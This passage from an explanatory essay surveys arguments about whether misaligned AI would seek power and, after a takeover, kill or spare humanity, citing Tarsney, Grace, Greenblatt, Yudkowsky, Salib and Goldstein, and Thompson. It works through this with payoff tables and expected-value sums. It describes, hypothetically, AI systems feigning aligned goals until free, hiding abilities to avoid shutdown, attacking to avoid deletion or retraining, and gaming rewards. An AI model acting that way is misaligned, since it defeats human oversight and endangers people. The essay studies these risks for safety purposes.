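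*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) answers Gallow and the earlier version of Thorstad's argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility and care only about final outcomes. At each point in a decision, an agent can bring about certain lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, as it might with extra money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position and will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because by doing nothing it can generally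 get whatever would have followed its death, and it has other options too.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different results largely because only Gallow's agents can care about their own actions. Tarsney thinks that letting agents care about their actions might not change much, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should presumably think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

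Tarsney concedes that his result often gives no prediction, because most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should choose the first position, because it is then certain to be satisfied, and the second would give it only an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which raises its chance from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type of agent is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

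The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Most such agents would have reason to seek it unless they already had excellent prospects or stood to lose a great deal by trying. This matters because Bostrom worries most about a superintelligence with no serious rival. In a world of many strong powers, where grabbing for more is dangerous, Tarsney thinks convergence might be of relatively little help in predicting what an AI would do.

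He also accepts that the goals of real systems may be nothing like random, and that one agent's power need not reduce another's. In a group of friends who would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, for example, everyone has absolute power over the pizza. But he expects agents to compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't give way. He adds that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent tending to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is fair, but a tendency to seek power is only the second of Thorstad's three claims.

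### Understanding a value and holding it

If goals aren't random, the answer depends on how far training misses its target. Training has already missed with small AI systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials.

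Thorstad doubts that a system clever enough to do this would misunderstand its instructions so badly. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives. Thorstad argues that systems with this much moral understanding don't need crude formulas as goals, and are less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction.

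But a system can understand a value without holding it, just as a con man has to know what an honest person would say. Tarsney explains that if orthogonality is true, training a system to be very good at working out means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes the danger as a system that understands which goal its trainers want and pretends to have it until it is free to pursue its own. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would hardly announce it. We would therefore expect GPT-4o's answer both from a system with good values and from a capable system hiding bad ones. How systems act when people obstruct them is better evidence of their values.

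Still, with this kind of understanding, developers no longer have to write human values down as a formula and risk leaving something out. Grace points out that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a system that has learned from many photographs almost never does. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, its values might differ from ours no more than one person's differ from another's. She accepts that this argument fails if training produces the pretender she describes, whose goal could be almost anything.

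### What kind of goal-directedness pays

Grace also questions whether companies would want an agent that seeks total control. An agent that always did whatever best served one fixed measure of success could have reason to control anything that might help. No physical machine can do all the calculation this requires, so every real agent falls short of it to some degree. Grace ranks systems by how close they come, starting with a thermostat. A thermostat that also opens the windows ranks higher, and a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing your culture and building a vast mining empire ranks far higher. She thinks a robot could tidy a house reliably using a huge number of simple reflexes, without searching for new methods or trying to improve itself.

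Buyers want a system that can take an objective and work out the steps. But if systems nearer the mining-empire end tend to do harm whenever their objective is slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose systems well short of that end. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She admits that buyers would probably still choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

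In 2022, Grace sketched a possible future in which most demand was for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That future has not come about, because companies now want agents too, including for long research projects that reflexes alone could hardly carry out. But an agent can work on a project for weeks and have no use for power once the project is finished. Grace compares this with a timed game of chess, in which a player who cares most about winning shouldn't spend the game acquiring resources to improve their chess. There may be little economic demand for AI with goals that reach a century ahead, since people rarely plan that far. She accepts that training for short-term goals might produce systems with much longer-term ones, but she sees no clear reason to expect it.

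## Would it spare us because sparing us is cheap?

If misaligned AI systems took over and people could no longer stop them, the systems might still let people live if doing so took almost none of their resources. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees that systems with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. But he thinks even a very small motive might prevent this.

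### What sparing people would cost

Greenblatt argues that sparing humanity would mainly delay an AI system's industrial expansion. The system could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume, even if it eventually boiled the oceans. He thinks this delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact and moving more of the industry into space would cause a longer delay, though probably still under a year and at most about three years.

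Delay matters to a system that wants as much matter and energy as possible, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay reduces that limit by about one light year. Since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the system would lose roughly 3 parts in 16.5 billion of everything within reach for each year it waited. The last column below uses a rough figure of 20 billion galaxies within reach.

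| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 66 billion | 0.3 |
| One year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 4 |
| Three years | 1 in 1.8 billion | 11 |

This agrees with Greenblatt's figure of well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might take closer to a trillionth.

### The sunlight argument

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky had already argued against a cruder version of this hope, the claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He imagines one that has surrounded the Sun with a shell of energy collectors, and asks what it would lose by leaving a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth.

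Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of 6,371 kilometres, at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres. The disc's area is π*r*², and at that distance sunlight is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth therefore intercepts

*r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

of the Sun's light, or about 1 part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Random generosity wouldn't help you much either. Arnault would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things at that price, and there are far more possible things than that.

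Keeping people alive would take much less energy than lighting the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take much more. Yudkowsky uses this comparison against his opponents. He argues that a superintelligence could keep people alive even in a small solar system if developers knew how to make it want them to live, and that a large solar system wouldn't help if developers didn't know how.

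That defeats the argument from size alone, but Greenblatt's argument doesn't rely only on size. He and Yudkowsky agree that sparing people would take a small share of a superintelligent AI's resources, and that a completely indifferent AI still wouldn't do it. They disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent.

### Where a little concern might come from

Christiano thinks it quite plausible that AI systems would care slightly about us. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, and sees many ways they might come to care a little about the civilisation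 that created them. He could accept odds as low as 50 per cent that they would, but not as low as 10 per cent. He adds that when so few resources are at stake, a slight wish for people to die would matter just as much as a slight wish for them to live.

Soares replied that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. To him, making an AI care even a tiny bit about actual people seems almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

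Greenblatt expects a different kind of concern, respect for what existing agents want. Humans have some of it, and he thinks an AI is reasonably likely to acquire a little even if its developers work on alignment only as much as they need to sell their product. A commenter objected that this generalises from a single example, humans. That is a fair objection to claims about minds in general, but a weaker one to claims about systems that learn from human writing. Such systems could still learn about respect without acquiring it.

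Another objection, in the comments on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that someone can care slightly about something and still spend none of their resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Likewise, a system might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, but prefer an extra galaxy to people. By the rough figures above, even a month's delay would lose it a third of a galaxy, or some 30 billion stars. If the system simply adds up the value of everything it owns, it will spare humanity only if humanity is worth more to it than those stars.

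Greenblatt answers that he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however rich one turns out to be. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He concedes that a system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people already using some of it. His argument therefore depends on the AI having something like a rule against killing existing people, because a mild liking for humans would be outweighed by the value of galaxies.

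### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. After a takeover, people would have little to offer the AI themselves, but an alien civilisation might trade for them. In the simplest case, the AI meets the aliens long afterwards and sells them living humans or scans of human brains. This requires aliens within reach who want people, and an AI that foresees the sale early enough to preserve the people or scans. Soares finds the sale of scans plausible. Being kept as a scan would be a poor form of survival, and Greenblatt counts an upload that nobody ever runs as a death.

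Acausal trade is a stranger possibility, because the two sides never communicate. Suppose a civilisation too distant to contact cares about human survival. It works out whether our AI is likely to spare people and, if so, devotes some of its resources to the AI's goals. The AI works out that such civilisations probably exist, and spares people in return for help it will never see.

This requires a lot of both sides. Each must predict the other well without any contact. The AI must care about things that happen beyond its reach, and it must reason in a way that allows such a bargain to influence its decisions. No one else can be offering it more for something incompatible with human survival. The AI must also work all this out before its industry has killed everyone.

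It is also doubtful that there would be buyers. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought they would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for our absence. The buyers might instead be humans in other branches of reality, if such branches exist and people in some of them kept control of their AI. The commenter expected those branches to be too rare for the people in them to have much to offer. Greenblatt replies to this kind of doubt that a few interested buyers would be enough, since sparing us would take so few resources.

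Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives reasons to think that powerful outsiders exist. The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations. There may be other universes, and we may be living in a simulation that someone runs. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever has the dominant influence at the largest scale, and suggests that its members may share norms. A superintelligence would be better than people at working out those norms, and might follow them out of self-interest.

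That could restrain an AI, but only if the norms protect weaker species, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know that they do. He also considers the possibility that the host consists mostly of AIs whose makers failed to align them. If such failures usually produced the same goal, he writes, the host might prefer our AI to be misaligned too.

### Doubt about being in a simulation

An AI that had just taken over the world might also suspect that it was being tested. Christiano suggests that people who had survived could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and then offer resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI that took this possibility seriously might spare people as a precaution.

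Very little doubt might be enough. Suppose that sparing people costs the AI a billionth of what it would control if its victory were real, and that passing the test would earn it a thousandth of the same amount. If *q* is the probability that it is being tested, sparing people pays when

*q* / 1,000 > (1 − *q*) / 1,000,000,000,

which means when *q* is more than about one in a million. The threshold would be even lower for an AI with goals that a modest amount of resources could satisfy, since it would hardly miss the billionth. Bostrom thinks human values are like this. We would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

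But the calculation assumes that all the testers want kindness. Some might reward ruthlessness, or want a perfect copy of humanity in storage. One commenter on Greenblatt's post compared this with Pascal's wager, which has to allow for many gods who want different things. If the AI thought that tests rewarding kindness and tests rewarding ruthlessness were equally likely and offered equal rewards, they would cancel out. The testers must also be willing to reward the AI with something it values, and the AI must care what happens outside the world it seems to be in. Greenblatt says it is unclear how all this would work out.

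### When a little concern is not enough

Even if an AI does have a small reason to keep people alive, Greenblatt describes three conditions under which they might die anyway.

The AI might be impatient, valuing resources now far more than resources later. A month's delay could then deprive it of more than a millionth of everything it wanted, instead of a 66-billionth. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would gain less from a takeover that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal.

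Several AI systems might be competing. Suppose two equal rivals each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. It will then be half the size of the other. Its share of their combined industry will have fallen from a half to a third, and it may have lost its chance of surviving a war. The rivals could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, if they could trust one another to do it. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could win quickly.

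Finally, the AI might never get round to sparing us. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these take few resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might do better than they do, and considers this kind of neglect possible but unlikely.

A small concern for people would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing might help the AI win. One commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war, and Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people.

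### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figures all assume a takeover has happened. They are guesses, and he describes the post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

| Question | His guess |
|---|---|
| Does the AI have at least a small motive to keep people alive? | 85% |
| If so, would it fail to save them from industry? | about 20% |
| Does industry kill a large share of people? | 25% |
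| Does industry kill everyone? | 15% |
| Does the AI kill everyone because it wants them dead? | 4% |
| Does the takeover itself kill everyone? | 5% |
| Does humanity die out, for any reason? | about 25% |
| What share of people die, on average? | about 50% |

The first two rows give 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt then cuts the 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough to 15, because he sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more than slightly. This leaves a 28 per cent chance that the motive is missing or fails, which he lowers to 25 because some systems might not want to expand quickly. The three routes to extinction add up to 24 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the overall expected share of people who die is 25 per cent plus 35 per cent of the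 remaining 75, or about half.

"Death" here includes changing someone without their consent into a very different person, but not an upload the person agreed to. Many people would define death differently.

The 85 per cent estimate matters most, and much of it depends on outsiders offering the AIs something in return for sparing us. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough about us for their own reasons at 35 per cent. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide the motive, as long as the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for another outcome. If these motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original figure. But he accepts that they are linked, since both depend on how natural it is for minds to be kind. That link lowers the total, as do the conditions he attaches to trade.

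Here is what happens to the result if only the first guess changes and the chance of failure stays at 15 per cent.

| Chance that the AI has a small motive | Chance that the motive is missing or fails |
|---|---|
| 85%, Greenblatt's original guess | 28% |
| 35%, his later guess for the AI's own concern, without trade | 70% |
| 15%, the upper guess of the commenter who doubted the buyers | 87% |

Anyone who gives no weight to trade with unseen civilisations should therefore be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt's headline figures, even if they accept everything else he says. He has since become somewhat more pessimistic, and in the same comment he raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills most people from 25 to 35 per cent.

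### Few deaths or extinction

An average of 50 per cent could mean that half of humanity dies or that there is an even chance everyone dies. John Clark Levin, another writer on AI who has responded to Greenblatt's post, expects something closer to the second. He thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back rather than wait while the oceans boiled, so the AI would either lose or set out to exterminate them. Defences also tend to work until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. Levin also compares the problem to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill roughly half the passengers.

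The comparison is loose, as he acknowledges. A pilot in a crash can't choose how many passengers die, but a system in full control could decide to keep any number of people alive. Some disasters also kill an intermediate share of people, as the Black Death did when it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, but it applies only while people can still resist, and Greenblatt's argument about industry concerns the period after they no longer can.

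Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent die. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures without an AI takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. These figures are consistent if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 89 per cent. On that reading, the futures in which almost everyone survives are those without a takeover.

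## Could trade and law make peace pay better than conflict?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone if it gained more by trading with them than by fighting them. People deal peacefully with strangers whose goals they don't share, partly because courts enforce contracts and partly because both sides hope to do business again. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the Virginia Law Review, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should extend this arrangement to capable AI systems, protecting people by giving the systems some of the rights that companies already have.

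The proposal mainly concerns systems of roughly human ability, which people couldn't be sure of controlling but which might lose a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to a system that could overpower humanity with almost no loss to itself and needed nothing from people. They think even some superintelligences might not meet both conditions.

### Why each side would attack

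Under present law, an AI system is the property of whoever made it. Its owner may copy, alter or delete it, and the police and courts will side with the owner. Owners have good reason to use these powers. If a system shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company would much rather run a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system can't pursue its other goals in its spare time, because the company owns all of its time. A system that foresaw being replaced would have reason to act against the company first, and to disable the governments that would otherwise help it.

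Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between humanity and AI. Each player can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

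If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it rests on four plausible assumptions: the winner gains resources that the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and a war that both sides start destroys the most. But these assumptions don't settle the order. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the victim could hit back, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to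 keep it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real game might be like this. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model explains how war could start but not how likely it is.

Threats of legal punishment wouldn't help in this situation, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

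The law could instead give an AI a right against deletion and forced changes to its goals. Humans could still make it work for them, but they would have to treat it less harshly. In the model, this right moves 1,500 in payoff from humans to the AI when it obeys.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

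Now humans do best to exploit the AI, and the AI then does best to obey. But this peace is fragile because it depends on *t*, the amount the right transfers from humans to the AI. The AI obeys only if *t* is more than 1,000, which is what it could get by fighting. Humans prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it only if 5,000 − *t* is more than 3,000, so *t* must be less than 2,000. If the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* would have to be both more than 1,000 and less than 999, so no right of this sort could keep the peace.

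The AI would also have little reason to trust the promise. Humans make the laws, and they would be better off revoking such a right because they lose whatever the AI gains from it. If the AI expected them to revoke it later, it would have reason to attack while it could. Humans might also want to attack before the AI grew stronger.

A contract not to attack each other would be no better, because humans would have no court to sue in if the AI took over, and the AI could not sue if humans deleted it.

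### Many small bargains

Courts can enforce smaller deals. An AI needs computing power for almost any goal, so it might design a vaccine in exchange for time on a company's computers. Without an enforceable contract, each side would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing in return. Here are the payoffs for an ordinary sale, with the buyer's first.

| | No contract | Enforceable contract |
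|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays and seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the buyer keeps the bargain | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Only the seller keeps the bargain | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Neither does | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The sale without a contract is another prisoner's dilemma. With a contract, a side that cheats has to pay damages and ends up with 2 instead of 5, so both sides keep the bargain.

For its contracts to be worth anything, an AI would also need property rights, so that its owner or the government could not take what it had earned. It would need the right to sue for damage to itself as well, so that people could not dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

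Repeated trade can be worth more than an attack, which ends the game. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and an attack is worth 5,000, each side will have earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades. The game then looks like this.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade. But a side that expects an attack still does best to attack, so the two could go to war merely because each expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the rights in place before AI systems become dangerous. Giving up some control while they still had it would show that humans meant to cooperate.

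The model makes trade look safer than it is. In the model, an attacker forfeits its earnings from earlier trades, because the 5,000 is its total payoff for the whole game. A real attacker would keep those earnings and compare the gains from attacking only with the gains from future trade.

The model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But if each round counts for *d* times as much as the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never passes 3,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance each round that trade will break down for good has the same effect as a *d* of 0.999. The patience required depends on how often the two sides trade. With daily trades, an AI could value gains a year away at almost 20 per cent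 less than immediate ones and still prefer peace. With one trade a year, it would have to discount those gains by less than 0.06 per cent.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not carry over to AI, which, unlike people, could copy itself or replace its trading partners with machines. Trade doesn't always prevent war between humans either. Britain and Germany were major trading partners before they went to war in 1914.

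Self-interest does not always protect property either. The article gives the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, although this stifled the country's trade. A parliament might likewise vote to confiscate a fortune earned by an AI. However, Salib and Goldstein point out that foreigners and foreign companies often have no vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

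An AI might also spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to improve or copy themselves. They would also require AI systems to disclose how they used their computing power, with severe penalties for breaches. These penalties could work because an AI with property would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights could at worst delay a war that would otherwise start at once, though they accept that humans might be less likely to win the later war. But an early war is the default only if humans and AI systems start in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI would have stayed peaceful under present law, giving it the means to grow rich might create a new danger.

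### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Since war destroys things that both sides want, there should usually be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), a standard work in political science, explains why states sometimes fail to reach one, and much of the explanation also applies to humans and AI.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave them more than that. The same holds if the AI is much stronger. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent from war and humans could expect 8 per cent, so both would prefer any deal that left humans with between 8 and 28 per cent. Bargaining could therefore preserve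 peace with a very strong AI, but perhaps on poor terms for humans.

Hidden information can prevent a deal. If each side thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect to get 56 per cent of the resources from war, and no division could give both that much. Talking might not resolve the disagreement, because both sides have reasons to mislead. An AI might hide its abilities to avoid being shut down, or exaggerate them to get better terms.

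A deal can also fail because nothing forces the parties to keep it later. Suppose humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now but expect the AI to have a 90 per cent chance in a few years. On average, fighting now would get humans 64 per cent of the resources. If they wait, the AI will have no reason to leave them more than 28 per cent. It could promise them more, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger. Humans might therefore attack at once, even though both sides would have preferred a lasting agreement.

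In a separate paper, "Will AI and Humanity Go to War?", Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI. AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly. This strengthens the case for denying AI systems privacy and the right to improve themselves, since privacy would hide their strength and self-improvement could quickly change it.

### An AI too strong to punish

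Private law needs courts that can enforce it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers what would happen as people lost the power to enforce the law. His model has a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them it needs zinc, which people own.

At first, people can still punish the AI. It gets *S* if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, *E* if it buys the zinc, and −*P* if it steals and people punish it, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. The AI therefore buys the zinc if it expects punishment and steals it otherwise. People will punish a theft only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, so they might tolerate many small thefts even when they are strong enough to stop them.

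Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, where they expect to lose less. The AI can instead "skim", taking a smaller amount *T* in each period so that people stay. Stealing everything brings *S* once and only *s* in each later period, where *S* > *T* > *s*. If the AI values each period at δ times the one before, it skims when

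δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 60 and *s* = 30, the AI skims if δ, the weight it puts on the next period, is at least 0.57. If δ were lower, it would take the 100 and let people leave.

If the rivals collude or one AI defeats the rest, people have nowhere to go. The same inequality still applies. People who have lost everything have less incentive to produce more zinc, so the AI's later income falls to *s* even though nobody leaves. A patient AI would therefore tax people instead of robbing them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he can keep taking a share of it. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that building AI systems with only short-term goals, which some researchers favour as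 a safeguard, could make robbery more likely.

This peace might be grim. Thompson writes that the same logic applies to slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as that meant extracting more from the slaves.

In the last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future income from people to protect. People can respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves. That is too little for the AI to bother stealing, but the AI may pay in advance for a larger amount. If it gets *E* from trade and *I* from ignoring people, it pays in advance when the weight it puts on the later delivery is at least *I*/*E*. With *I* = 40 and *E* = 50, that weight must be at least 0.8. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The strategy would be hard to repeat with a superintelligence.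 Billions of people would have to hold back production together, and although the AI couldn't steal zinc that hadn't been mined yet, it might force people to mine it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

These conditions are too narrow because they cover only cases where people produce something the AI wants. Thompson does briefly consider a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human resources but does harm as a side effect, for example through pollution, and he suggests that people might bribe it to stop. But a self-sufficient AI might not value anything people could offer.

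### When patience becomes dangerous

An AI that gained something from people might gain more by using their land and energy itself. Suppose that trade with people brings it *g* in each period. Without people, the same resources would bring it *r*. Removing people costs *C* once, and each period counts for *d* times as much as the one before. Peace is then worth *g*/(1 − *d*) and war is worth *r*/(1 − *d*) − *C*, so war pays if

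(*r* − *g*)/(1 − *d*) > *C*.

The table takes *r* − *g* = 2 and *C* = 100.

| Discount factor *d* | Total gain from replacing people | Does war pay at a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | No |
| 0.97 | 67 | No |
| 0.98 | 100 | It breaks even |
| 0.99 | 200 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | Yes |

Patience now works against people, because the AI pays for the war once and collects the extra 2 for ever. If trade were worth more than the resources, *r* − *g* would be negative and war would lose at every level of patience. Patience therefore protects people only while their output is worth more than the resources they occupy. Thompson's model assumes this, since robbing people always leaves the AI with less income later. It doesn't allow for an AI that replaces people and earns more than it did from taxing them. (Even slight concern for people would help here, because it would in effect raise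 *g*.)

A risk of defeat deters a patient AI better than a one-off loss does. Suppose *g* is 10, *r* is 12 and war carries a probability *q* of destroying the AI. The average return from war is then 12 × (1 − *q*) a period. If *q* is more than one in six, this is less than 10, and even an AI with unlimited patience would keep the peace. This supports Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that an unreliable off switch could still be useful. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover, which would be a weaker deterrent if the AI could eventually rebuild the factories. But a patient AI might also wait until it had found a way round the switch, and people who foresaw this would again have reason to attack first.

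### Comparative advantage and a living wage

The economic principle of comparative advantage is a reason to expect human work to keep some value even if machines became better at everything. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice could do the job faster. In the same way, an AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

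People could still sell their work at some price, but they might not be able to live on it. Similarly, horses could still work after cars arrived, but few earned enough to cover their upkeep. An employer won't pay a person more for a job than it would cost to have a machine do it. If an AI can do a day's human work with $1 worth of chips and electricity, the daily wage can't be more than $1. A worker whose food, housing and heating cost $5 a day couldn't live on that wage. AI companies or the AI systems themselves might also raise these living costs by bidding for the same land and energy.

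Property wouldn't solve the problem by itself. People who owned land could live on rent even if nobody wanted their labour. But an AI that could seize the land wouldn't need to pay rent, so the owners would be safe only while something else deterred it.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but argue that a lot depends on which resource limits the AI. If it is short of energy, people are competitors, and the AI has a strong incentive to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of specialised chips, people aren't using what it needs most. Suppose a maintenance job would take an hour of chip time, which the AI could otherwise use to find primes worth $50 to it. The AI and a worker who needs $5 to live could agree on any wage between $5 and $50 for the job. As the AI got better at finding primes, an hour of chip time would become more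 valuable, and so would a worker who saved it. A very capable AI might also end an energy shortage by developing fusion power, leaving chips as the bottleneck.

They give other reasons why human work might last. People may stay better than machines at some delicate physical jobs for longer than expected. And if AI made most goods very cheap, the few services that still needed people could take up a larger share of spending.

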